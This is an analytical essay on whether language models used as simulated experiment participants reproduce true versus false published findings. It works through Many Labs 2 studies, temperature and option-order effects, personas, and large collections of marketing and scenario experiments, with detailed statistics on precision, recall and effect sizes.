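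The trolley study shows that a uniform answer does not always hide an effect. In each run, GPT-3.5 judged both diverting the trolley and pushing the man. It called the diversion permissible in 36% of runs and the push in none. People make the same distinction, with 71% accepting the diversion and 17% the push. Park and colleagues left the study out of their count because the planned statistic is undefined when one share is zero, but comparing the two percentages would show a clear difference. Still, GPT-3.5 rejected the diversion in most runs, while most people accept it.

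In the side-effect study, a company chairman starts a profitable programme knowing that it will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman does not care about either effect. People blamed the chairman for the harm (an average of 6.03 on a seven-point scale) far more than they praised the chairman for the help (2.54). GPT-3.5 gave the maximum rating in almost every run of both versions, so this difference disappeared.

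Park and colleagues suggest that the answers were so uniform because of the training text, the later training that rewards preferred answers, or filters that OpenAI applied to the model's inputs and outputs. They could not determine which, because they did not have access to the necessary information.

### Reversing the options and adding personas

When the team reversed the order of the options, GPT-3.5 still gave six of its nine uniform answers in at least 90% of runs. The other three fell below that threshold, which shows how much the outcome of a simulated experiment can depend on the order of the options.

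When the $50 came first, the share of runs choosing the unlikely kiss fell from 100% to 54%, while the share choosing the certain kiss stayed at 100%. The model therefore showed no effect with the kiss first, and a large effect in the opposite direction to the original finding with the $50 first. In the side-effect study, reversing the scale changed the usual answer about the helpful chairman from "a lot of praise" to "no praise". Blame for harm barely changed, so the model now showed an extreme form of the asymmetry found in people. A researcher who had used only the reversed scale would have reported a successful replication.

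The political question produced the largest reversal. The moral foundations study asks people to rate their politics on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, then to rate how much considerations such as fairness, loyalty and purity matter to right and wrong. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs when that option came last, and "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when that came last. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to choose the last option on long scales and the first when there were only two.

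The moral ratings hardly changed with the political label. On a scale from 0 to 5, human conservatives rate loyalty to the group, respect for authority and purity an average of about 1.1 points higher than human liberals do. The gap between the model's self-described conservatives and liberals was 0.1 points. Both groups were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals, and Park and colleagues conclude that the model's moral outlook leans right. Another reading, which they partly allow for, is that GPT-3.5 rated most things as highly relevant. It gave fairness more weight than human liberals do, and authority more weight than human conservatives do.

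The answers might also have been uniform because the prompts described nobody in particular. To check this, the team used silicon sampling, giving the model a random combination of gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education in each run, and asked again whether pushing the man is permissible. In all 982 runs, which covered 384 different personas, the model answered that it is not. But the team tested only this question, on which 83% of people agree. A question that divides people more evenly, such as whether to sign the release for the supermarket commercial, would have been a harder test.

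### What eight studies can show

GPT-3.5 missed or reversed five of the eight original findings, including two that are true of people, so it was not just repeating the published record. It also did not reliably filter out false findings, since it reproduced one of them with an effect several times the original size.

There are too few studies to estimate precisely how often GPT-3.5 reproduces true or false findings. If the studies are treated as independent draws, reproducing one of four false findings is compatible with an underlying rate from about 1% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval), and reproducing two of four true findings is compatible with 7% to 93%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the data cannot show whether GPT-3.5 was more likely to reproduce a true finding than a false one. The comparison between the model's 37.5% and the human 50% is just as uncertain, because the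 two figures differ by only one study (three versus four).

These small counts depend on which studies are included and how the scenarios are presented. Including the trolley study would raise the successes to three out of five, and swapping the parents in the custody scenario might remove the only case where the model reproduced a finding that had failed to replicate. The results also come from one old model at one temperature, and Saynova and colleagues have since run the same 14 experiments on newer models.

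Testing more findings would help more than running the model more times. If a model reproduced 25% of false findings and 50% of true ones, a researcher would need about 58 findings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Many Labs 2 contains only 28 findings in all.

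## Newer models on the same studies

Saynova and colleagues repeated the same 14 experiments in March 2025 with four newer models. Because replicating a study with people is slow and expensive, they wanted to know whether simulated participants could identify the published findings most in need of a human replication. This works only if models reproduce true findings more often than false ones, so the study is also a test of how often newer models produce echoes.

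### Four models at up to four temperatures

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and three much smaller ones that anyone can download: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. "8B" means 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. All four models are now old. Saynova and colleagues ran the small models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and GPT-4o at the first three, for a total of 15 combinations of model and temperature.

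GPT-4o answered all of an experiment's questions at once. The small models follow instructions less reliably, so they received one question at a time, with their earlier answers added to the prompt. A difference between GPT-4o and the small models could therefore come from the format as well as the model.

The team dropped a study from a setting if the model failed to return a permitted letter for 20% of the requested answers. Some models refused to answer the disgust study, and high temperatures produced random text. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen and Mistral gave usable answers for only five of the 14 studies.

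### Precision, recall and F1

Nine of the 14 findings held up in Many Labs 2 and five failed. Treating each reproduced finding as a prediction that it will hold up in people, Saynova and colleagues score the models with three measures:

precision = held-up findings reproduced ÷ all findings reproduced

recall = held-up findings reproduced ÷ all held-up findings tested

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

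GPT-4o's results at temperature 1.0, taken from the study's appendix, show how the scores work.

| Study | GPT-4o's effect | p | Reproduced? | In people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | d = 0.10 | 0.033 | **Yes (echo)** | Failed |
| Movie star | d = 0.37 | < 0.001 | **Yes (echo)** | Failed |
| Disgust | d = 0.46 | < 0.001 | **Yes (echo)** | Failed |
| Life satisfaction | q = −0.51 | < 0.001 | No, opposite | Failed |
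| Custody | d = −15.73 | 0.79 | No | Failed |
| Traffic ticket | d = 1.05 | < 0.001 | Yes | Held up |
| Side effect | d = 10.39 | < 0.001 | Yes | Held up |
| Moral foundations | d = −0.10 | 0.22 | No | Held up |
| Shop discount | odds ratio = 0.92 (1 means no effect) | 0.71 | No | Held up |
| Classroom | d = −0.17 | < 0.001 | No, opposite | Held up |
| Gift | d = −8.69 | < 0.001 | No, opposite | Held up |

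In this setting, GPT-4o reproduced five findings, and only two of them held up in people, for a precision of 0.40. It reproduced two of the six tested findings that held up in people, for a recall of 0.33. Its F1 is 0.36.

At temperature 0.5, the same model had a precision of 0.80, with four correct reproductions and one echo. Small changes account for the difference from temperature 1.0. The goal-pursuit effect was 0.06 at the lower temperature and crossed the significance threshold at the higher one. GPT-4o gave enough usable answers to the disgust study only at 1.0, which added another echo. The consumer study also dropped out at 1.0 and the classroom effect changed sign, which removed two correct reproductions.

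### Do the scores beat a simple guess?

The best score in the abstract is an F1 of 0.77, for Mistral at temperature 1.0. Two settings reached 0.80, but on only five studies each. Predicting that all 14 findings would replicate, without running a model, would give a precision of 9 ÷ 14 = 0.64, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.78. F1 does not count the failed findings that a model correctly does not reproduce, so it is a poor measure for a method meant to detect failures.

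*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* cites the 77% as an accuracy, but the accuracy of that setting was 73%. Mistral reproduced five of the seven findings that held up and one of the four that failed, so it was right on eight of 11. Predicting that every finding would hold up would have been right on seven of 11, or 64%. If Mistral's six reproductions had been spread at random across the 11 findings, there would have been about a 20% chance that at least five of them were findings that held up.

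Pooling the 15 settings gives stronger support for the method. The models reproduced the original result in 44 of 108 tests (41%) of findings that held up in replication, and in 8 of 63 tests (13%) of findings that failed. These tests are far from independent, because each finding appears up to 15 times and the side-effect study accounts for 12 of the 44 reproductions. Without that study, the rate for findings that held up is 34%, still well above 13%.

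A positive result from a model was therefore somewhat informative. Of the 52 reproductions, 85% were of findings that held up in people, compared with 63% of all the tests. A negative result was much less informative. When a model did not reproduce a finding, the finding had failed in people 46% of the time, compared with 37% overall. Negative results matter most for Saynova and colleagues' goal of finding studies that deserve another look.

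For 12 of the 15 settings, the appendix lists one more study than the summary table. For GPT-4o at temperature 1.0, for instance, the appendix has 11 rows, but the table reports 10 studies. The extra row appears in exactly the settings that include the life-satisfaction study, so the reported counts probably leave that study out. No model reproduced its finding, so including it doesn't change precision, recall or F1. The appendix also labels two of Qwen's results as temperature 0.5, but they must belong to 0.1, because the reported scores for 0.1 are correct only if those two results are included.

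### The failed findings that each model reproduced

The table lists every significant effect for the five findings that failed to replicate, with the temperature first and the effect size in brackets. Effect sizes for the life-satisfaction study are values of q.

| Failed finding | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | **Echo:** 1.0 (0.10) | None | **Echo:** 0.1 (0.16) | Opposite: 0.1 (−0.13) |
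| Movie star | **Echo:** 0.1 (0.16), 0.5 (0.40), 1.0 (0.37) | None | None | None |
| Disgust | **Echo:** 1.0 (0.46) | **Echo:** 0.5 (0.15) | Opposite: 0.1 (−0.35), 0.5 (−0.22) | **Echo:** 1.0 (0.11) |
| Life satisfaction | Opposite: 0.1 (−3.95), 0.5 (−1.08), 1.0 (−0.51) | Opposite: 0.5 (−0.50), 1.0 (−0.23), 1.5 (−0.20) | Opposite: 0.5 (−0.33), 1.0 (−0.18) | Opposite: 0.5 (−0.85) |
| Custody | None | Opposite: 0.1 (−0.42), 0.5 (−1.04), 1.0 (−0.84), 1.5 (−0.64) | Opposite: 1.0 (−0.16), 1.5 (−0.30) | Opposite: 1.0 (−4.66), 1.5 (−2.62) |

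There are eight echoes and 20 significant effects in the opposite direction. The custody figures are hard to interpret. GPT-4o has a d of −15.73 with a p of 0.79, but a difference between two averages that large would be significant with 1,000 runs per condition. The d value looks like the output of a regression that breaks down when nearly all the answers in a condition are the same.

Excluding custody, there are 16 combinations of model and finding. Six include an echo at some temperature, six include a significant reversal, and four include neither. Models with no special tendency to repeat failed findings would produce about this balance of echoes and reversals.

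Five of the eight echoes are also small, with a d below 0.20, and two of those barely pass the significance threshold of about 0.09. The three larger ones all come from GPT-4o, in the movie-star and disgust studies.

At all three temperatures, GPT-4o chose the kiss over the cash more often when the kiss was unlikely, as people did in the original study. Temperature cannot reverse the direction of a two-option effect, so the three results amount to one observation. Park and colleagues found that changing the order of the options could create or remove a large difference in this study with GPT-3.5, and nobody has reported that check for GPT-4o.

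In the disgust study, Saynova and colleagues compare the average ratings of how intentional the encouragement of gay and heterosexual kissing was. People in Many Labs 2 rated the two almost the same. GPT-4o rated the encouragement of gay kissing as more intentional, whereas GPT-3.5 and Qwen rated the encouragement of heterosexual kissing as more intentional. Because the comparison uses average ratings, the borderline link with disgust sensitivity does not affect whether these results count as echoes.

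None of the four newer models echoed the custody finding, the only one GPT-3.5 echoed. If echoes came mainly from recall of famous papers, different models should tend to echo the same findings, since their training texts probably overlap heavily. The disgust finding is the only one that more than two models echoed. GPT-4o echoed three findings and each small model echoed one, which could point to recall because larger models generally memorise more of their training text. But GPT-4o also received its questions in a different format, and a difference of two findings is weak evidence.

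### Moral findings that held up

The newer models were also unreliable on moral findings that hold for people. The exception was the side-effect finding, which all four models reproduced in all 12 settings where the team could compute an effect.

On the trolley problem, Qwen's answers, like people's, treated diverting the trolley as more acceptable than pushing the man at all three temperatures that produced usable answers. GPT-4o gave usable answers only at temperature 0.1, and they showed the reverse effect (d = −1.84). Mistral gave uniform answers at 0.1 and unusable ones above that.

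In the moral foundations study, GPT-4o reversed the human difference between conservatives and liberals at two temperatures, and Llama reversed it at three. Qwen and Mistral each reproduced the human difference at only one temperature.

### How low temperatures inflate effects

The size of an effect in these results depends heavily on the temperature.

| Study and model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
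| Side effect, GPT-4o | 15.12 | 21.55 | 10.39 | Not run |
| Side effect, Mistral | 6.36 | 4.38 | 3.04 | Dropped |
| Consumers, GPT-4o | 6.53 | 0.59 | Dropped | Not run |
| Trolley, Qwen | 8.33 | 1.96 | 1.32 | Dropped |
| Gift, Qwen | −15.74 | −1.84 | −1.16 | −0.79 |
| Classroom, Llama | −4.42 | −0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Gift, Mistral | Not computable | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Qwen's trolley effect almost exactly matches the human effect (d = 1.35) at temperature 1.0, but it is six times as large at temperature 0.1.

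Uniform answers can inflate d quickly. Suppose nearly every run answers 5 in one condition and 4 in the other. Lowering the temperature further barely changes the difference between the averages, but it keeps shrinking the standard deviation. If one run in 100 gives the other condition's answer, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and d is about 10. If one run in 1,000 does, d is about 32. If none does, d is undefined. In this example, a d of 21.6 requires only a one-point difference and about two such answers per 1,000 runs. A handful of runs can therefore determine whether a low-temperature effect is 10, 30 or undefined.

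Saynova and colleagues expected temperature to change only the spread of the answers, and they judged from histograms that it did. But in three cases, changing the temperature reversed the direction of an effect that was significant both times. These were the classroom study with Llama and with GPT-4o, and the gift study with Mistral. A change in spread alone cannot reverse the sign of d, so the averages must have moved too. This can happen on a rating scale when less likely answers are chosen more often.

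All three reversals concern findings that replicated in people, so whether a model was scored right or wrong on them depended on the temperature. Mistral's F1 of 0.77 includes the gift finding, with a d of 0.10, but Mistral got that finding wrong at temperature 0.5.

### Effects that cannot be computed

Saynova and colleagues count a finding as not reproduced when the answers are too uniform to compute its effect. Most of these cases occur at the lowest temperature.

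| Temperature | Held-up findings reproduced | Failed findings reproduced | Tests with no computable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 of 34 | 2 of 19 | 29 of 53 |
| 0.5 | 14 of 32 | 2 of 19 | 5 of 51 |
| 1.0 | 14 of 29 | 4 of 17 | 1 of 46 |
| 1.5 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 21 |

This rule makes the models look better at recognising failed findings than they are. Mistral at temperature 0.1 has a precision of 1.0 because it reproduced two findings that held up and none of the five that failed. Four of those five had no computable effect, and in the fifth, goal pursuit, the model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. A program that always answered A would also reproduce none of the failed findings. Llama also has a precision of 1.0 at this temperature, but it reproduced only one finding, the consumer effect.

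Of the 55 tests in which a model did not echo a failed finding, 17 had no computable effect. Excluding such cases raises the echo rate from 13% to 17%. It also raises the reproduction rate for findings that held up from 41% to 49%, because the rule counts uniform answers to those studies as misses. The models therefore still reproduce a larger share of the findings that held up than of those that failed, but the very high precision scores at low temperatures mean little.

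The effect size d can also be undefined when the effect is enormous. If every run gives one answer in the first condition and a different answer in the second, the two conditions differ as much as possible, but the standard deviation within each is zero. Qwen's custody result at temperature 0.1 may be an example, since the appendix reports a p-value of practically zero but no effect size. Comparing the raw percentages or averages would distinguish such cases from those where the two conditions were identical.

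### A pilot with personas

Saynova and colleagues gave their models no personas. Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* describes a pilot that compares plain prompts with silicon sampling on studies from Many Labs 2. They presented it in July 2026 at IMEBESS, a social science conference in Prague. Their personas include psychological traits, such as the Big Five personality dimensions, as well as demographic details.

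Personas raised the average variance of the answers by a factor of 2.4. The standard deviation therefore rose by a factor of about 1.5, so the same difference between averages would give a d about a third smaller. This increase is modest given that Abdurahman and colleagues found people's answers to a moral questionnaire had at least 43 times the variance of GPT-3.5's.

The abstract reports its results as percentages, but the studies are few enough to work out the counts. The human replication rate of 52.9% fits nine of 17 findings, and the other percentages fit the counts below.

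| | Agreement with personas | Agreement without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that held up in people | 55.6% (5 of 9) | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| Findings that failed in people | 14.3% (1 of 7) | 0% (0 of 7) |
| All findings | 37.5% (6 of 16) | 7.7% (1 of 13) |

The totals cover 16 of the 17 studies with personas and 13 without. The missing studies may have been impossible to analyse because the answers were uniform. If so, adding personas made three of them analysable. Counting those three as misses would make the rate without personas 1 of 9 for findings that held up.

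These counts are too small to estimate the rates of agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 21% to 86% for five of nine findings and 0.4% to 64% for one of six. The apparent benefit of personas could therefore be real and large, or mostly due to chance.

### Disagreement is not always an echo

Saynova and colleagues' models avoided 87% of the possible echoes, while Wong and Maier's models agreed with the human result on at most one of seven failed findings. The two studies seem to contradict each other if a reader takes the second figure to mean that the models echoed the other six findings.

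The figures probably measure different things. Wong and Maier call a finding replicated when the new result matches the original in both significance and direction, and they seem to compare the models with Many Labs 2 in the same way. Under that standard, a model can disagree with a failed replication without reproducing the original finding. If people showed no effect, a model disagrees when it shows a significant effect in either direction, including the opposite of the original. If people showed a significant reversal, as in the movie-star study, a model that shows no effect also disagrees.

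The other reading counts any result short of an echo as agreement. It implausibly implies that, without personas, the models echoed all seven failed findings but reproduced only one of the six that held up.

In Saynova and colleagues' data, GPT-4o at temperature 1.0 produced three echoes, so on their scoring it was right about two of the five failed findings. On the stricter standard, it matched the human result on none of the five. It showed a significant reversal for life satisfaction, where the paper lists the human result as not significant, and no significant effect for custody, where people showed a reversal.

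Across all four models at temperature 1.0, the share of failed findings they got right drops from 13 of 17 (76%) to 6 of 17 (35%) under the stricter score. The stricter figure depends on the life-satisfaction study, where the human difference was slightly reversed (q = −0.07). That difference would be significant with the several thousand people typical of Many Labs 2, and counting it as a reversal raises the stricter score to 9 of 17 (53%).

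Much of the conflict could therefore come from the definition of agreement. The number of echoes in the pilot is unknown, and with personas it could be anywhere from zero to six of the seven. The abstract does not give the separate effects, the temperature or the model names, which would be needed to narrow that range.

### Other differences between the studies

The two teams also used different models, prompts and selections of studies, and such choices can change the result a great deal. The published version of *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* includes a second test, which repeats in 66 ways an earlier silicon-sampling study of how well a model reproduces the associations between people's answers to different questions. The correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the set-up.

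The paper's first test varied the model, the temperature, the amount of demographic detail and whether the model answered questions together or one at a time. The studies by Saynova and colleagues and by Wong and Maier differ in at least the amount of demographic detail. Within the Saynova study, GPT-4o and the smaller models differ in whether they answered questions together or one at a time. No set-up did best on every measure, so neither team could have chosen one known to be right.

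Personas do not help every model. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain prompts with three kinds of participant description in ten newer models. Its main score estimates how often the model and the human study support the same conclusion. Adding demographic details raised the score for six models and lowered it for four. A fuller life story raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 0.52 to 0.59 but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.54 to 0.48.

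These changes are much smaller than the jump from 17% to 56% in Wong and Maier's pilot. But Liu and colleagues scored only findings that later human studies supported, so we can't tell from their results whether personas make echoes more or less common. More varied answers would make a trivial difference less likely to reach significance, which should reduce accidental echoes. But a persona also gives the model more cues about how such a person is expected to behave. Describing a devout conservative, for example, could make the disgust finding more likely to appear.

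## Large collections of published experiments

Many Labs 2 includes a human replication of every finding, but only 14 of its experiments can be run as text. Other researchers have tested models on collections several times that size. These larger studies give more precise percentages, but they compare the models only with the original published results. A model that matches an original result may have correctly predicted how people behave, or it may have reproduced a finding that would fail to replicate.

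### 156 scenario experiments

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) simulated scenario experiments, in which people read about an invented situation and say how they would respond. The first version of the paper used only GPT-4. The final version, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, an account from the team's own university, the experiments came from five leading journals over the previous decade and involved nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions.

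In Cui and colleagues' study, the three models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions. Cui and colleagues count an effect as reproduced if the model's result is significant and in the original direction. A main effect is the difference one factor makes by itself, for example if a manager's apology raises trust. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, for example if an apology raises trust only when employees already liked the manager.

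The simulated effects were also about two to three times as large as the originals on Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation, so an original correlation of 0.25 would become 0.47 to 0.64. In the 2024 version, only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects lay above the original study's confidence interval. Human replications, by contrast, usually find effects smaller than the published ones.

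The models reproduced fewer findings when the experiment concerned race, gender or ethics. Li Ning, who led the team, attributes this to the safeguards that developers build in. The models tended to give ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. They therefore probably reproduce findings in moral psychology at a lower rate than the overall one.

The team sometimes changed the original text before giving it to the models. Some models misunderstood ideas that are familiar to people, or gave identical answers in every run, so the researchers added explanations and set constraints to imitate a varied population. These changes are reasonable, but the researchers knew the published results when they made them. If they made any of the changes because a model failed to match the original result, the final score would be too high for true and false findings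 alike. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* showed that such changes can matter a great deal.

### 133 marketing findings

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) repeated 45 experiments from 14 papers published in the *Journal of Marketing* between January 2023 and May 2024. The lead author works for Viewpoints AI, whose software ran the simulations, so the company has an interest in a high score.

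The software gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a separate persona for each of the 19,447 participants in the original experiments, matching the ages, genders and other characteristics that the papers reported. It showed the model the original advertisements and packages, including the pictures. Claude matched the published result for 84 of 111 main effects (76%) and 6 of 22 interactions (27%).

In these totals, Yeykelis and colleagues also count a match when neither the people nor the model showed a significant effect. Their appendix lists the p values, so readers can separate these matches from the rest.

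| Original result in people | Findings | Counted as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Significant main effect | 87 | 73 (84%) |
| No significant main effect | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Significant interaction | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| No significant interaction | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Claude reproduced 84% of the positive main effects but hardly any of the positive interactions. It also showed a significant main effect in 13 of the 24 cases where people had not. These 13 cases make up almost half of the 27 mismatched main effects, although the paper describes the mismatches as effects that were significant in people but not in the model.

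One paper in the collection, on simple and complex packaging, accounts for 23 of the main effects. Of these, 18 were significant with human participants and all 23 were significant with Claude. Claude reproduced every positive finding in this paper, but so would a program that always reported an effect in the expected direction. In a paper on how consumers react when one company buys another's brand, however, people's purchase intentions changed significantly in all eight experiments that measured them, and Claude reproduced the change in only three.

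Yeykelis and colleagues report that Claude matched 83% of the findings with the smallest original p values and 53–62% of the other significant ones. This gap comes partly from the interactions, most of which had weaker p values. Among significant main effects, Claude reproduced 51 of the 58 with a p of 0.001 or less (88%) and 22 of the 29 with a larger p (76%), a difference that could easily arise by chance. A clearer difference would be encouraging, since strong original evidence also makes a finding more likely to replicate in people.

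The team also checked whether the papers were in Claude's training text. When asked, Claude reported no knowledge of them, but models' accounts of their training text are unreliable. For five of the papers, the researchers then asked ten personas to pick the paper's exact text from four passages. For each of four papers, all ten personas chose the same wrong passage. For the fifth, three chose correctly, about what guessing would produce. This test can detect only memory of exact wording.

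A last set of simulations varied a single experiment, in which people preferred a camera if its advertisement mentioned that a university had helped to develop it. Claude reproduced this preference in the original experiment and in nine or ten of 20 variations (the paper's text and table disagree about personas who were expert photographers). The preference held for tax software and espresso machines but not for washing machines, and it disappeared when the personas were 18 to 22 years old. Yeykelis and colleagues treat these results as clues to where the human finding applies. But the team did not test the variations on people, so the results could just as well be quirks of the model.

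### A perfect simulation would not score 100%

Yeykelis and colleagues note that 76% compares well with the success rate of human replications, and they conclude that AI personas do at least as well, "and perhaps better". This follows only if all the published findings are true. If half of the findings in a collection would fail to replicate with new participants, a model that answered exactly as people do would reproduce only half of them. A higher score would mean it was reproducing false findings.

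The smallest number of false findings that a given score implies is easy to work out. Let t be the share of the findings that are true, in the sense that they would hold up in a large replication. Let a be the share of true findings that the model reproduces, and b the share of false ones. The overall share it reproduces is then

R = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Since a cannot be more than 1,

b ≥ (R − t) ÷ (1 − t)

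Suppose a model reproduces 76 of 100 findings, and 50 of the 100 are true. At most 50 of those 76 can be true, so at least 26 are false, which is 52% of the 50 false findings. The table gives this minimum percentage for several values of t. The scores of 73% and 81% are the lowest and highest main-effect rates in Cui and colleagues' study, and 84% is Claude's rate for the significant main effects in the marketing study.

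| Share of findings that are true (t) | R = 73% | R = 76% | R = 81% | R = 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| 50% | 46% | 52% | 62% | 68% |
| 60% | 33% | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 37% | 46% |
| 80% | No minimum | No minimum | 5% | 20% |

Once t is as high as R, the score no longer sets a minimum on how many false findings the model reproduced, because the true findings alone could account for the whole score. But the model may still have reproduced many false ones. If 80% of the findings were true and the model reproduced true and false ones equally often, a score of 76% would mean that it reproduced 76% of the false ones.

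The bound also generously assumes that the model reproduces every true finding. With R at 76% and t at 50%, a model that reproduced 90% of the true findings would have to reproduce 62% of the false ones. Newer models can miss far more than 10% of the true findings. Liu and colleagues scored only hypotheses that later human research supports, so t is close to 1 by design. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. For example, people tend to choose a sure option when a problem describes gains and a gamble when it describes losses, but the models often chose the sure option in both cases.

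That 50% does not apply directly to the other collections. If half of the findings were true, a model that reproduced half of the true ones and all of the false ones would score only 75%, still below 76%. Liu and colleagues used different experiments, many of them classic studies of reasoning and economic games, and a different scoring method.

Higher scores from larger models are ambiguous in the same way. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced three of the nine, and the 72-billion-parameter version reproduced seven. The larger model may simulate people better, or it may be more likely to produce whatever effect the researchers expected.

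### How many of these findings are true?

About half of published findings in the wider literature replicate, but that figure may not apply to these journals. Yeykelis and colleagues cite estimates from neighbouring fields. In sensory marketing, two of ten influential studies replicated. In operations management, six of ten replicated, two gave mixed results and two failed. Another review found that 8 of 41 studies of interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other studies.

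There are reasons to expect a higher rate for the main effects in the marketing collection. Two-thirds of the significant ones had a p of 0.001 or less, which chance rarely produces. Some are nearly obvious, such as people rating better service more highly. The papers are also recent. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats newly published psychology studies, argues from its first 12 replications that p-hacking (trying several analyses until one is significant) has become less common in the past 15 years, though it acknowledges that 12 is a small number.

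Claude reproduced 84% of the 87 positive findings, and it also showed significant effects for 54% of the main effects that were null in people. If it reproduced false findings at that same 54% rate, always in the published direction, at least 65% of the positive findings would have to be true. If fewer are true, Claude must reproduce false findings more often than it produces effects where people showed none.

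For main effects, a t of 60–80% therefore seems more plausible than 50%. Even within that range, the minimum share of false findings reproduced varies from zero to 60%, depending on the model and the collection, so it is unclear from a score of 76% or 84% whether a model is good or bad at recognising false findings. The effects are also not independent, since three of the 14 marketing papers supply more than half of the main effects.

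The case is somewhat clearer for interactions. In *All is well that replicates well*, Crede and Sotola (2024) analysed 244 tests of interactions from four leading journals in the organisational sciences, a field that overlaps with Cui and colleagues' collection. They estimate that 37% would replicate. If that rate applied to the interactions that Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 46–63% of the time, the models would have reproduced at least 14–41% of the false ones. But the 37% estimate is the chance of a significant result in a repeat of the same size. Larger repeats would confirm more of the real effects, which would raise the replication rate and lower the 14–41% bound.

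### Significant results where people showed none

When the original study had found no significant effect, the models Cui and colleagues tested produced one in 68–83% of cases. This shows how readily the models produce effects that people did not show, even with no positive finding to repeat.

When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one about as often as they reproduced effects that studies had found. They were much better at predicting the direction of effects. If the directions had been random, the models could have reproduced at most about half of the published findings. A simulated result is therefore useful evidence of which way an effect would go, but weak evidence of whether people show the effect at all. Models are likely to echo false findings as a result, because a false finding usually points in the direction the researchers expected, and a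 model can often infer that direction from the text.

Li Ning's more favourable explanation is that human experiments are noisy. People get distracted, while repeated runs of one model are nearly identical, so the model may detect a real effect that the human study was too small to find. Cui and colleagues cite the models' narrower confidence intervals in support of this, but warn that the models may overestimate the effects.

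The explanation can work in principle. Suppose a factor has a true effect of d = 0.1 in people. A study with 100 people per condition would detect it about 11% of the time. If a model gave the same average answers as people with a fifth of the standard deviation, its d would be 0.5, and 100 runs per condition would detect the effect 94% of the time. The original null result would then be a false negative, and the model's positive result would be correct.

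But lower noise would only narrow the spread of the answers, and Li also describes larger differences between the conditions' averages. In the GPT-3.5 study of scarves and coats, the difference was more than twice the human one. Much of the spread in people's answers also comes from their different tastes and values rather than noise, so a sample without that variety does not measure the same population more accurately.

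*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) lets us compare several effects within one experiment. The human data come from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. The researchers gave three models a persona for each participant and applied the same statistical analysis to the human and model ratings. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that the label explained (partial η²), and how much higher ratings were for headlines that favoured the rater's own political side than for those that favoured the other.

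| | Variation explained by the label | Advantage for own side, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | About 0 |

Llama's ratings depended far too much on the label and not at all on whether the headline matched the persona's politics. Llama was therefore not simply a less noisy version of a person, since lower noise should have made the political difference easier to detect as well. GPT-5.2 came close to the human figures on both measures, so a capable model doesn't have to exaggerate. This was a single experiment, though, and GPT-5.2 might do worse on others. Liu and colleagues tested ten models and found that, among simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size, and more were too large than too small.

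GPT-4o showed the movie-star effect in the original direction, but Many Labs 2 found it slightly reversed. Random variation between people cannot explain this disagreement, because such variation mostly averages out across several thousand participants.

Lower noise may still explain some of the extra effects in the large collections, since an experiment with a modest sample can miss a real effect. Researchers could estimate how many by repeating a random selection of the null experiments on several thousand people each. If Li is right, most of the effects should appear in the same direction as in the models, but smaller. If the extra effects are mainly false positives, the differences should stay close to zero or go in either direction.

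## Predicting experiments the model cannot have read

A language model cannot recall experimental results made public after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. A model that relied entirely on recall would therefore predict older experiments well and newer ones badly. Several teams have tested models on results the models could not have read, and most found that the models predicted them well.

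Some of these teams simulate participants, while others ask the model directly how large an effect will be. For a direct forecast, the model is given every condition, whereas a simulated participant is given only one. A direct forecast can also use information about research from the model's training data, such as the fact that published effects tend to shrink when studies are repeated. The same model could forecast that a finding will fail to replicate and still reproduce it when simulating the participants.

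### Seventy survey experiments

In a July 2026 *Nature* paper, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested simulated participants on 70 preregistered survey experiments. The experiments used nationally representative samples of Americans and included 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Using silicon sampling, the researchers had GPT-4 estimate how a varied set of imaginary Americans would answer the survey questions in each condition, then compared the average answers between conditions.

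GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. People and GPT-4 must therefore have made partly different mistakes.

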